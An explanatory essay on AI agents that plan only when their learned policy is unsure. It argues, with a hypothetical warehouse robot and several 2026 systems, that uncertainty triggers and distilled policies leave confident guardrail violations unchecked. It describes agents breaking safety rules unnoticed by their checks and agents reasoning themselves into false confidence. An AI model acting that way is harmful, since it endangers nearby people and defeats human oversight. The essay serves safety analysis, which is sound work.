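# Why a learned policy's low uncertainty does not mean that little is at stake

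## What does it mean for an AI system to plan only when it is unsure?

Some robots and software agents can either act immediately on what they learned in training or plan first, by working out where each possible action would lead. Planning is slow, so in one common design the system plans only when it is unsure of its immediate response.

A hypothetical warehouse robot plans only when it is unsure. It carries bins from the storage racks to the packing tables, and its route crosses a lane that forklifts use. The site's rule is to stop at the painted line and check the lane before crossing. The robot has crossed many times a day for months and the lane is nearly always empty, so it rolls over the line at an even speed. A spilled carton in an aisle makes its learned policy uncertain, so it halts and plans a way round, but it never does this at the forklift lane because its policy is confident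 there.

The quick response comes from a reactive policy, a learned function that maps the current situation straight to an action without looking ahead. It turns camera images into a wheel command in what *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes as a single forward pass of a neural network. A planner is a slower procedure that predicts the results of candidate actions and chooses among them. To do this it needs a world model, which takes the present state and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. A guardrail is a constraint that the system's actions should satisfy whatever its task is. For example, a robot should stop at the line whether it is carrying bins or going back to its charger. The stakes of a situation are the harm that a wrong action would do there. A wrong turn in an empty aisle wastes a few seconds, but a wrong move in the forklift lane can put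 a driver in hospital.

### Where the guardrail sits in LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that uses both kinds of decision-making, and it makes strong claims about the design's safety. In this design, a perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes actions and carries them out. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a "configurator" prepares the other modules for each task.

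The cost module matters most here. It turns any state, real or imagined, into a single number for how bad that state is, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted set of hard-wired terms; for a robot, these might register excessive force on its body or dangerous heat. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Guardrails belong in the intrinsic cost. LeCun wants this cost to be immutable, closed to learning and to outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift. He also warns against letting the configurator adjust its weights in complicated ways, since that could make the agent's basic drives, including "safety guardrails", hard to control. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, shows a "guardrail objective" made of immutable terms as a separate part of the diagram from the task objective.

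The agent can act in two modes, which LeCun names after the fast "System 1" and slow "System 2" of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Mode-2 is the planner. When the robot nears the painted line in Mode-2, perception estimates the current state, s[0], and the actor proposes a sequence of actions, perhaps to keep rolling. The world model then predicts the states s[1], s[2] and so on up to s[T] that the sequence would produce. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores:

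F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and prediction and scoring repeat until the actor settles on a sequence with low F. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, looks again, and starts over. Control engineers have long called this model-predictive control. LeCun's addition is that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

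The guardrail applies at the scoring step, to every predicted state in a sequence. One sequence might take the robot into the lane without stopping. If the state records whether the robot has stopped, the guardrail term gives that sequence a high penalty before the robot moves, and the actor switches to a sequence that includes the stop. However, the guardrail only penalises unsafe sequences and does not forbid them. A planner that minimises the sum of all the terms will accept a small guardrail penalty if doing so lowers the other terms by more, so the protection depends on how people set the weights.

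In Mode-1, a reactive policy A takes the current state and returns an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). The cost module still runs, but it scores the state the agent is already in and stores the score in memory for the critic to learn from later. The agent may also run the world model one step ahead, then correct the model by comparing its prediction with what happens. Neither result is used to choose the action. LeCun writes that the reactive process "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost." Our robot in Mode-1 might therefore record a high cost once it is standing in the forklift lane, too late to keep it from entering.

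### From planner to policy

LeCun expects agents to move skills from the slow mode to the fast one. An agent in his design can run several policies at once, but it has only one world-model engine, which can serve one task at a time. So he proposes distillation, which means training a reactive policy to reproduce the actions that a planner or a stronger model chose. The agent first works in Mode-2, the slow mode, and produces an optimal action ǎ[t] for each state s[t]. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), a measure of the difference between that action and the policy's own. LeCun describes the skill as "compiled" into a policy that no longer needs careful planning.

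In the formula, D only compares one action with another. The guardrail term helped to select ǎ[t], so it shaped the pattern in the examples (stop here, roll on there), but the term itself remains in the cost module and the finished policy never uses it. Suppose the warehouse repaints the line two metres further back. A planner with the updated guardrail stops at the new line on its next run. The distilled policy has no guardrail term to update, so someone has to retrain it unless the old examples happen to carry over.

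Distillation can still be useful. A policy distilled from a planner that always stopped at the line will probably stop there too, and it will choose that action much faster. LeCun also describes using the policy's output as a first guess that Mode-2 then improves. This reduces the search, and the guardrail term still scores every predicted state. The agent skips that check only when it sends the policy's action straight to the wheels.

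### "Safe by construction"

In the Harvard slides, LeCun asks for systems that are "controllable & safe", and "by design, not by fine-tuning." His final claim is that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction." He contrasts these systems with large language models, which power chatbots and which developers train to behave well. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese-language report on an interview he gave in 2026, explains his reasoning. Such training makes a dangerous output less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an input unlike the training data can always cause one. An objective-driven system would simulate candidate actions, discard those that violate a safety constraint and pick the best of the rest, so its design would prevent violations.

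A distilled policy fails LeCun's own standard. When it behaves well, it does so because it was trained on good examples. The argument from construction applies only to actions produced by the minimisation, so it does not cover Mode-1 actions.

In his 2026 statements, LeCun discusses only the planning case. AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, is building world models, and its website promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The text does not mention reactive policies or distillation. LeCun made a milder claim at the time of the company's funding round in March, saying that the systems would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models, in remarks carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. In April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses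 a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences is a very bad way to go about it and "might be dangerous". He was speaking of today's AI agents, but his statement, taken literally, also describes Mode-1.

In an interview reported by 鉅亨網, LeCun accepted that designers may get the cost function wrong and that the world model may predict badly, but replied that engineers can find and fix such faults, unlike the errors of a language model. The Harvard slides list planning with an inaccurate world model among the problems still to solve. The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design leads to controllable AI only if someone first solves a hard open problem about the intrinsic cost module. LeCun remains unworried about AI agents escaping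 control. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames the year's incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed containment, and calls them "totally preventable".

All of these exchanges concern how well the planner would work once the system uses it. Whether the system uses it at all is a separate question, and LeCun's account of the two modes gives no rule for switching between them. He comes closest to one in a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, where he associates planning with "a new situation that you've never faced before". Uncertainty-based designs turn this natural idea into a mechanism.

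### How a system measures that it is unsure

A system can be unsure in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Forklifts reach the crossing at irregular moments, and a year of traffic records would improve the robot's estimate of how often they come, but it still couldn't predict whether one is coming now. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A robot that has never driven on a wet ramp does not know how its wheels will grip, but it could learn this with some practice on the ramp. The border between the two depends on what the system can observe. With a camera at the corner, the robot could see some of the forklifts coming instead of having to treat their arrival as chance. Authors also define the terms differently. LeCun's 2022 paper uses "epistemic" for information missing from the agent's picture of the present state,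 and lists the effects of limited training data separately.

Epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind for deciding when to plan, because it should be high where the policy has had little training. The usual way to measure it is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting values. In situations like those in the training data, training pushes the networks towards the same answers. In other situations it doesn't, and their answers tend to differ, so disagreement is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

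Labiosa and Hanna give the calculation for continuous actions such as speeds and steering angles. Each of M networks proposes an action μᵢ with D components. The system acts on the average of the proposals, and its uncertainty score is the variance across networks, added up over the components:

u(s) = Σⱼ Varᵢ[μᵢⱼ], with i running over the M networks and j over the D components

For example, three networks each output one component of an action, the robot's speed in metres per second. On a wet ramp that the robot has never seen, they output 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The average is 1.0, and the variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is (0.64 + 0 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.43. At the forklift lane they output 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The average is 1.5 and the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.007, one sixty-fourth of the variance on the ramp. The lane is a familiar state, meaning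 that it resembles situations in the training data, and the measured uncertainty there is low.

When the system must choose from a short list of actions, such as left or right, Labiosa and Hanna use a different score. They average the probabilities that the networks assign to each action and compute the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Three networks that each give left and right equal probability get the same score as three that disagree, with one giving all its probability to left, one giving all of it to right and one splitting it evenly. The first three may have learned that either turn will do.

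### Why call the planner only sometimes

An uncertainty trigger is a rule that calls the planner, or a human, when the policy's measured uncertainty passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, the robot plans on the wet ramp and follows its policy at the forklift lane. Some systems replace the fixed threshold. Labiosa and Hanna, for example, train another policy to make the choice, with u(s) as one of its inputs.

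People want such a rule because planning takes time. In Labiosa and Hanna's setting, every action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan that looks k steps ahead takes another αk units, where α is the time per step of search. If α is 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 5 units to compute and 10 to carry out. Planning wastes those 5 units on familiar ground, where the policy would have covered the same distance in 10 steps, but saves 10 units on unfamiliar ground, where the policy might wander for 25.

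Labiosa and Hanna assume in their problem definition that the policy performs almost as well as the best possible policy within its training distribution but may do far worse outside it. The saving depends on this assumption. When it holds, a planner could hardly improve on the policy in a familiar state, so the system only needs to measure familiarity to decide when to plan. Labiosa and Hanna note that drivers do something similar when they follow a well-known route with little thought and start deliberating in a strange town. If the system calls a person instead of a planner, there is even more reason to do so sparingly, since nobody can supervise every wheel command of every robot in a warehouse.

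At the painted line, the three networks agree, so the score of 0.007 stays far below the threshold and the planner doesn't run. Only the planner uses the guardrail term, so the term doesn't affect the decision. If the policy had learned to stop at the line, the three networks would have agreed on a speed near zero, and the score could have been just as low. The trigger can therefore receive the same score whether the robot obeys the rule or breaks it. Breaking it here is a confident violation, which is an action that breaks a guardrail while the policy's measured uncertainty is below the trigger's threshold.

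## How do existing systems decide when to plan, and what do they leave unchecked?

In 2026, several groups built uncertainty triggers for simulated robots, grid puzzles and language-model agents. Four of these systems show the range of designs. They differ in how they measure uncertainty and in what they do when it is high, but all four execute the reactive policy's actions unchecked when it is low.

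### What the systems measure

Labiosa and Hanna compute their disagreement score, u(s), from an ensemble of four networks. They train a meta-policy, in place of a threshold, to choose between one reactive step and a short, medium or long plan. It learns through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to reach the goal in the least total time. Its inputs are u(s), the distance left to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three.

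The meta-policy never receives the state itself, such as the positions of walls and boxes. Labiosa and Hanna withhold it because a meta-policy that used the raw state could fail in unfamiliar states, just as the reactive policy does. This precaution is sensible, but in the warehouse such a meta-policy would receive only a low u(s) and the distance to the packing table, with nothing to indicate the forklift lane.

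Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, get their measurement from a single network. Their system, PACT, plays FrozenLake, a game in which a character must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. PACT runs its policy network several times on the same observation and randomly switches off some of the network's units each time, a technique called dropout. Each run i gives a probability pᵢ(a) to every move a, and p̄(a) is the average over the N runs. The score is the average divergence of the runs from that average:

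U = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log [pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]

Suppose three runs each split their probability evenly between left and right. Every run matches the average, so the score is zero. If one run puts all its probability on left, one puts it all on right and one splits it evenly, the score is (0.69 + 0.69 + 0) / 3, or 0.46. The formula measures disagreement among the runs, which the entropy of the average cannot do. The score is also zero when all the runs put all their probability on the same move, even if that move leads into a hole.

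To set the threshold, Gavenski and colleagues ran the policy on a separate set of maps, found an average uncertainty score of about 0.09, and chose 0.1. The threshold is therefore based on how unsure the policy usually is and doesn't take the holes into account.

Fast-TD-MPC, the system that Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) present in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, ignores the policy's action altogether and measures how unusual the state is. An encoder turns each state into a vector z, and the system computes the Mahalanobis distance,

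g(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the average of the vectors for familiar states and Σ describes how those vectors vary. For a single quantity, g is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If a robot usually rolls at 1.5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a speed of 1.7 gives g = 4.

The decision to plan then depends on which states count as familiar. Goh and colleagues run the fast policy and, in the simpler of two modes, count every state it visits as familiar. If a warehouse robot crosses the forklift lane on every trip without stopping, then crossing the lane that way would count as familiar. In the other mode, a state counts only if the policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner earns on average at the same point in the task. This would exclude the lane only if crossing without stopping reduced the robot's reward. The default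 threshold in the simpler mode is the median score on held-out states, which is cautious because about half of the policy's ordinary states score above it. Goh and colleagues also try thresholds up to the 99th percentile.

A language-model agent can rate its own confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to follow every proposed action with a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation of its uncertainty. An action goes straight to the environment if its confidence is at or above a threshold, which is 0.85 by default and 0.95 for research tasks. The ratings are only as good as the model's ability to recognize its own errors, but the method works with commercial models that give no access to their internal probabilities.

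### What happens when the trigger fires

Calling the planner helps enforce a guardrail only if the planner's objective includes it, and in two of these systems it doesn't. Labiosa and Hanna use A*, a classic search algorithm, with a perfect model of the environment. The search penalises each unit of time by one point and has no penalty for violations. The planner in Fast-TD-MPC samples 512 candidate action sequences, predicts the reward of each with a learned world model, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It too has no constraint term. A designer could write a rule into the reward, but as these systems stand, calling the planner at the painted line would only produce a better optimised way to cross it.

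PACT checks each plan for safety before the agent follows it. Its planner is a small language model with two billion parameters, which proposes one move at a time while a hand-written function simulates the result. A verification module then tests whether the agent can carry out the whole plan, whether the plan breaks a safety constraint and whether it reaches the goal. If the fifth move leads into a hole, for example, the module flags that move and sends the plan back for correction. Once a plan passes, the agent follows it and bypasses the reactive policy. The check is weaker on slippery ice because the simulation assumes that the agent never slips. The module can therefore approve a route along the edge of a hole, and replanning after a slip helps only if the agent is still on the ice.

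PACT's verification module checks candidate plans but never the reactive policy's own moves. PACT sends every observation to both the policy and the planner, so the planner works in the background while the policy moves the character. A plan that is ready and verified takes over even if the policy's uncertainty has stayed low throughout. When uncertainty exceeds 0.1, the agent stops and waits a set time for a plan. If the time runs out, the policy gets control back.

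This leaves two kinds of move unchecked. The first is a confident move that the policy makes before any plan is ready, which can happen early in the game or, with a slow language model, during much of it. The second is a move after a timeout, when the system lets the policy act despite having measured that it is unsure. The background planner makes confident violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, and how much it helps depends on how quickly it produces a plan compared with how soon the agent could reach the nearest hole.

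In Zhang and colleagues' agents, the slow process is reflection. The model reconsiders its action using a prompt that includes the doubts it stated earlier. It makes three parallel attempts, each with up to three rounds of revision. The system then scores each distinct action by adding the confidences of the attempts that chose it and dividing by three. If two attempts choose "go to shelf" with confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, and the third chooses "look again" with 0.95, the actions score 0.57 and 0.32, so the agent goes to the shelf. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent was working from only its last few steps, the system loads the full history and reflects again.

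Reflection is planning only in a loose sense, because no world model predicts what the action will do. It also focuses on the concerns that the agent itself raised. The prompt includes the full context, including any rules in the original instructions, but no step checks the new action against those rules. If the agent raised a concern about the date of a report but not about whether it may send the report, its reflection will probably focus on the date.

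### What selective planning gains

The practical case for these triggers is strong. Labiosa and Hanna tested theirs in five environments, with half of the tasks unfamiliar to the reactive policy. They measured return as minus the total time spent planning and acting, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Meta-policy | Reactive policy only | Best fixed plan length | Meta-policy without the uncertainty input |
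|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | −73.9 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | −27.9 |
| Fetch (robot arm) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | −16.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | −25.0 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −41.2 |

The meta-policy beat every fixed strategy in all five environments, though only slightly in DoorKey and Navigation. It also adapted to each environment. It chose the reactive policy 77% of the time with the robot arm, but only 20% of the time in Navigation, where that policy sometimes got stuck on objects.

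In Box Push, the most interesting case for safety, the agent has to push three boxes onto marked squares, and a box in the wrong corner can stay there for good. Removing the uncertainty input lowered the return from −24.3 to −73.9, well below the return from always making plans of medium length. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the meta-policy learned to avoid reactive control where a mistake would be final. So an uncertainty signal can help an agent avoid mistakes it can't undo.

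This is possible in Box Push for two reasons. A stuck box greatly delays the agent, so the training objective penalizes the error. The policy's errors also presumably fall mostly in the unfamiliar half of the tasks, where the uncertainty signal is high. Neither is true of crossing the forklift lane without stopping. The history of recent observations was a more valuable input than uncertainty in Box Push. Removing it lowered the return further, to −110.7, perhaps because the meta-policy could no longer detect whether the agent was making progress.

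Fast-TD-MPC has the broadest tests, covering 103 simulated control tasks from four benchmarks. Checking familiarity takes about 0.2 milliseconds and a planning step about 26, so skipping a plan saves nearly all the time it would have taken. On DMControl, a benchmark of simulated bodies that walk, swim and balance, planning at every step gave an average return of 820 and took 27.3 milliseconds per step. The fast policy alone gave 623 and took 1.6 milliseconds. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the system planned on 18% of steps and averaged 785 at 6.5 milliseconds per step, or 96% of the planner's return in about a quarter of the time. Across all four benchmarks, this setting made the system about 2.7 times faster on average.

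The trigger also responded when conditions changed. Goh and colleagues added noise to the sensors and motors, shoved the simulated bodies, applied stray forces and altered gravity, all at once. On DMControl, the share of steps with planning rose from 18% to 45%, and the system kept 95% of the return that full planning earned under the same disturbances, while taking half the time per step. In one run, a sudden kick hit a walking figure at step 312. The distance score jumped above the threshold, the planner took over for several steps, and then the fast policy resumed. An uncertainty trigger is meant to do this. The fast policy alone did much worse under disturbance, with an average return of 405 against 586 for the combined system.

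In the same tests, Goh and colleagues also compared their trigger with a fixed schedule that plans at regular intervals whatever the state. The trigger did clearly better on DMControl, with a return of 785 against 743 at nearly the same speed. But on MyoSuite, a benchmark of simulated hands with muscles, planning on every tenth step matched the full planner's success rate of 40%, while the trigger called the planner on 60% of steps and reached 37%. Goh and colleagues conclude that choosing when to plan matters most when only a few states need planning, and that a fixed schedule is otherwise a simpler alternative.

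Language-model agents gained as well. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the success rate rose from 63.6% for a standard agent to 74.3%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it rose from 29.3% to 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues combine the trigger with a memory of past doubts, but the trigger accounts for most of the improvement, since agents with the trigger but not the memory reached 72.9% and 38.6%. Agents that double-checked every action did worse, at 66.4% and 33.4%, though the comparison is a little unfair because they had neither the three parallel attempts nor the explanation of doubts.

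One task shows how the gain arises. The agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It found the bowl on a desk, but the lamp was elsewhere. The standard agent repeatedly picked up the bowl, looked at it and put it down until it ran out of steps, twice stating a confidence of 0.95. The agent with the trigger proposed looking around the desk again and stated a confidence of 0.8, low enough to start reflection. It then noticed that the lamp was missing, went to look for it, and finished within ten actions.

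The new system succeeded where the standard agent failed in 14.3% of all ALFWorld tasks, and the reverse happened in 3.6%. Reflection itself caused some of these new failures. In one, the agent correctly identified a pen, then questioned whether it was a pencil and went to a drawer. Zhang and colleagues also describe "delusional confirmation", in which an agent with justified doubts reasons its way to a wrong plan and becomes much more confident. If a later step relies on that confidence, the trigger is less likely to fire again.

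PACT's results are good too, but they are weaker evidence about its trigger. In FrozenLake, PACT reached the goal in 98% of runs on a six-by-six map, 93% on a slippery one and 100% on an eight-by-eight map, while its reactive policy alone succeeded in 93%, 64% and 79%. The language model alone succeeded in less than half of its runs on every map, so the combination clearly helps. However, a background plan can take over without the trigger, and Gavenski and colleagues do not test PACT with the trigger removed. They credit the gain to the agent's commitment to verified plans.

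They also tested ASK, an earlier system from *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), which queries a language model for advice on a single step when dropout-based uncertainty is high. ASK scored 0.89, 0.63 and 0.74 on the three maps, slightly below the plain reactive policy on each. Choosing when to ask was apparently not enough to help when the advice was poor.

### What the designers assume about familiar states

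All of these systems save time by trusting the policy in some states, and their designers give similar reasons for doing so. Labiosa and Hanna assume the policy is near-optimal in familiar states. Gavenski and colleagues call trained policies "reliable within familiar territory", and Goh and colleagues argue that planning in routine situations "offers little benefit relative to its cost". *When to ASK* goes further and describes its uncertainty threshold as "a crucial trade-off between computational cost and safety". On that view, raising the threshold reduces safety only because the policy gets no help in more of the states where it is uncertain, which leaves out any danger in states where it is confident.

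"Optimal" here refers to whatever the designers chose to reward, which in Labiosa and Hanna's setting is speed. A robot under this objective loses points when it stops at the painted line, so in a familiar warehouse the near-optimal policy is to drive through without stopping. The assumption can be true and the robot can still break the rule on every trip. The policy's certainty about an action is separate from the harm the action can do, and this objective counts only time.

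The assumption does not always hold even for ordinary performance. On ManiSkill2, a set of four tasks in which a robot arm picks up and stacks objects, full planning succeeded 65% of the time and the fast policy alone 19%. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, Fast-TD-MPC treated 87% of the states it met as familiar and succeeded only 32% of the time, probably because the familiar set was filled with states the fast policy had visited, including those from failed attempts. Goh and colleagues' stricter mode, which adds a state to the familiar set only if its reward is good enough, succeeded 48% of the time with its most cautious threshold, though it also planned on about half of all steps. With only four tasks and very wide error margins, the exact figures deserve little weight.

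The reverse happened on Meta-World, a set of fifty tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. The fast policy alone succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the planner. Yet the same threshold triggered the planner on 39% of steps, in states that were unusual but that the policy could handle.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to considering stakes. They concede that a single confidence threshold applies the same risk tolerance to every step, although more doubt is acceptable in a search than in a final answer. They suggest that a future version could treat actions that spend money more cautiously than steps the agent can undo. They propose lowering the threshold for costly actions, but this must be a slip, because reflection starts when confidence falls below the threshold, so more caution requires a higher one. Raising it would help with payments the agent is unsure about,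 but an agent that states a confidence of 0.97 in a forbidden payment would still pass a threshold of 0.95.

The tests would not reveal a policy breaking a rule while confident. Labiosa and Hanna report time, Goh and colleagues report reward, success and computation used, and Zhang and colleagues report success and the accuracy of the stated confidence. None counts broken rules at steps where the trigger did not fire. FrozenLake comes closest, because falling into a hole breaks the safety constraint and earns no reward, but the published scores do not separate falls from other failures or show whether the policy was confident just before. Goh and colleagues recommend their trigger for safety-critical uses because an auditor can follow a single comparison between a score and a threshold. An auditor of the warehouse robot could confirm that the score at the forklift lane was low on every trip,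 and would see no sign of a problem in the log.

Fast-TD-MPC also detects an unusual state only after the system has entered it, a limitation that Goh and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using the world model to predict such states and call the planner earlier. That would help a robot about to skid on a wet ramp, but not one about to enter the forklift lane, because the lane would look as familiar in the prediction as it does on arrival.

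### How planning disappears as the policy learns

In the experiments described so far, the reactive policy stayed fixed while the system ran. Labiosa and Hanna also trained it during operation. Whenever the planner ran, they stored its states and actions, and after each round of experience they trained all four networks to copy the planner's actions in those states. This continually distills the planner into the policy, so the unfamiliar states that triggered planning become familiar.

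Labiosa and Hanna ran the experiment in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze. In all three, disagreement among the networks fell to a low level, and the meta-policy shifted towards reactive steps until it stopped calling the planner. They regard this as a success, and for these puzzles it is, because the policy had learned the planner's solutions and further planning would have wasted time. In a separate test with a fixed policy, the meta-policy also settled on purely reactive control when every task was familiar.

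If the planner included a guardrail term, the robot would plan often at first, and the term would score its routes. But each plan would make the next one less likely, until the robot stopped planning and the term no longer scored any routes. The robot would then follow the guardrail only as far as the four networks had learned to copy it. The fall in their disagreement would not show that they had copied it well, because networks that learn from the same examples can share the same mistake.

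Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the meta-policy would detect a later decline in the reactive policy, for example after new training overwrote an old skill. If the four networks forgot in different ways, their disagreement would rise and planning would resume, but if they all forgot the stop at the painted line in the same way, u(s) could stay low. Their test environments also contain no other agents and do not change while the agent plans, so nothing like a forklift could arrive and expose the loss.

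## Why does certainty about an action say nothing by itself about its harm?

At the forklift lane, the three networks output speeds of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 metres per second, and the robot crosses the line at their average of 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from each output gives −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average 0, so the robot stops at the line as the rule requires. The disagreement score is 0.007 in both cases because each output is as far from the average as before.

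### The shift argument

This works for any ensemble and any shift. Adding a constant k to every network's proposal μᵢ also adds k to the average μ̄, so the distances from the average stay the same:

(μᵢ + k) − (μ̄ + k) = μᵢ − μ̄

The variance is the mean square of these distances, so Labiosa and Hanna's score u(s) stays the same too. If an action has several components, each can have its own constant.

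Let c(s, a) equal 1 if action a breaks a guardrail in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. Its value depends on the action and on facts about the world, such as where the line is and whether the robot has stopped. At the line, c(s, 1.5) = 1 and c(s, 0) = 0, but the uncertainty u(s) is the same for both actions, so no function of u(s) can give the right value of c in both cases. A trigger that receives only u(s) therefore has to treat the two actions alike, even with a lower threshold or a learned rule in place of the threshold.

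The entropy score for discrete actions has the same property. Suppose the networks on average give "stop" a probability of 0.98 and "cross" 0.02. The entropy is about 0.098, and swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it. The distance score in Fast-TD-MPC ignores the action, so it is the same for a safe action and an unsafe one in the same state.

Although u(s) does not determine c(s, a), the two may still be correlated in practice. If engineers distilled the policy from a planner that always stopped at the line, low disagreement there is a fairly good sign that the robot will stop. But most of that assurance comes from what the engineers know about the training examples, since the score indicates only that the present situation resembles them.

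Statisticians call the part that the score misses bias. When networks learn to predict a target under squared error, their expected error splits into three terms:

expected error = noise + (bias)² + variance

Noise is the chance variation in the target, bias is the distance between the networks' average prediction and the correct value, and variance is the spread of their predictions around that average. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount changes only the bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard measures of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias. They trained an ensemble on artificial data from a curve that is hard to learn on the left and easy on the right. On the left, the networks' predictions were systematically wrong, yet the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The error appeared in the estimate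 of noise instead, although the true noise there was close to zero. A trigger based on disagreement between the networks would not have flagged those predictions.

Jiménez and colleagues regard this gap as fundamental, since measuring bias requires the correct answer and an ensemble has only its own predictions. They also find that many methods capture only part of the variance. Comparing networks trained on the same dataset from different random starting values shows how much those values matter, but not how much the policy would change with different data.

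Even a measure that included bias could miss the violation at the lane, because bias here is the distance from the behaviour shown as correct in the training data. If the examples show robots crossing without stopping, a policy that crosses at 1.5 metres per second has learned its target accurately, and all three terms can be close to zero.

### Familiarity and stakes in the warehouse

Familiarity and stakes can combine in four ways, and the warehouse has an example of each.

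| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An empty aisle: the robot follows its policy and saves time | The forklift lane: the robot follows its policy and nothing checks the action |
| **Unfamiliar** | A spilled carton in an empty aisle: the robot plans, though a mistake would cost a few seconds | A wet ramp with people working at the bottom: the robot plans, and a mistake could injure someone |

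An uncertainty trigger decides when to plan based on the policy's uncertainty (the row), but the harm depends on the column. Planning around the carton may get the robot to the packing table sooner, but it does little for safety. The trigger handles the aisle and the ramp well but fails at the forklift lane. Frequent crossings make that failure more likely to persist, because each one gives the robot more data and makes the lane more familiar.

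How much this matters depends on where the violations occur. As a hypothetical example, suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 decisions. In 200 of them the situation is unfamiliar, and the policy's action would break a guardrail 5% of the time, which gives 10 violations. In the other 9,800 the situation is familiar and the rate is only 0.5%, but that gives 49 violations. If the trigger separates the two groups without error and the planner never breaks a guardrail, the trigger prevents 10 of the 59 violations, about 17%, and the remaining 49 are all confident violations.

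The trigger is still choosing the best place to start. In unfamiliar situations, one violation is prevented for every 20 plans, compared with one for every 200 in familiar situations. If the robot can afford only 200 plans and has no other information, it should spend them where the trigger does. The trouble is that a tenfold difference in risk is too small to make up for a 49-fold difference in numbers. In general, the trigger prevents most of the violations only if

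(rate in unfamiliar situations) / (rate in familiar situations) > (number of familiar decisions) / (number of unfamiliar decisions)

Several changes would reverse the result. If the policy broke guardrails in 0.05% of familiar situations instead of 0.5%, there would be about 5 familiar violations, and the trigger would prevent 10 out of 15. The trigger would prevent more than half of all violations at any familiar rate below about 0.1%. It would also do so if the robot met more than about 900 unfamiliar situations in its 10,000 decisions, as it might in its first weeks at a new site. If an unfamiliar violation did five times as much harm on average as a familiar one, the trigger would prevent slightly more than half of the total harm while still preventing only 10 violations.

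The mix of situations also affects how well a trigger does in tests. Labiosa and Hanna made half of their test tasks unfamiliar to the policy, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a system can tell when to plan. But the same mix would make the warehouse robot's trigger look more effective than it is in the warehouse. With 5,000 unfamiliar decisions and the original violation rates, there would be 250 unfamiliar violations and 25 familiar ones. The trigger would prevent 91% of the total, compared with 17% in the warehouse, although the policy, planner and trigger would be the same.

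### Chow's rule, with the cost put back

The problem of when a machine should decline to decide predates these systems. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, which poor printing often made ambiguous. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) set out to minimise expected risk, using weights that the designer assigns in advance to measure the consequences of each decision. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting, or refusing to classify, a character and how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises.

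Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the rule for any set of costs. For each input, compute the expected loss of the best available answer, by multiplying the probability of each possible truth by the loss if that is the truth and adding up the results. Reject the input if this expected loss is greater than the cost of rejecting. In the simplest case every error costs the same and a correct answer costs nothing, so the machine should reject when

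probability of error > (cost of rejecting) / (cost of an error)

For a robot, calling the planner plays the part of rejection, but planning does not guarantee safety. Let p be the probability that the policy's action breaks a guardrail, p′ the probability that the planner's action does, C the cost of a violation and k the cost of planning. Leaving other differences between the two actions aside, acting at once has an expected cost of pC, and planning first has an expected cost of k + p′C. The robot should plan when

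(p − p′) × C > k

The difference p − p′ is the probability of a preventable violation. It equals p when the planner is perfect and zero when the planner is no safer than the policy. In the second case, planning is a waste no matter how high the stakes are.

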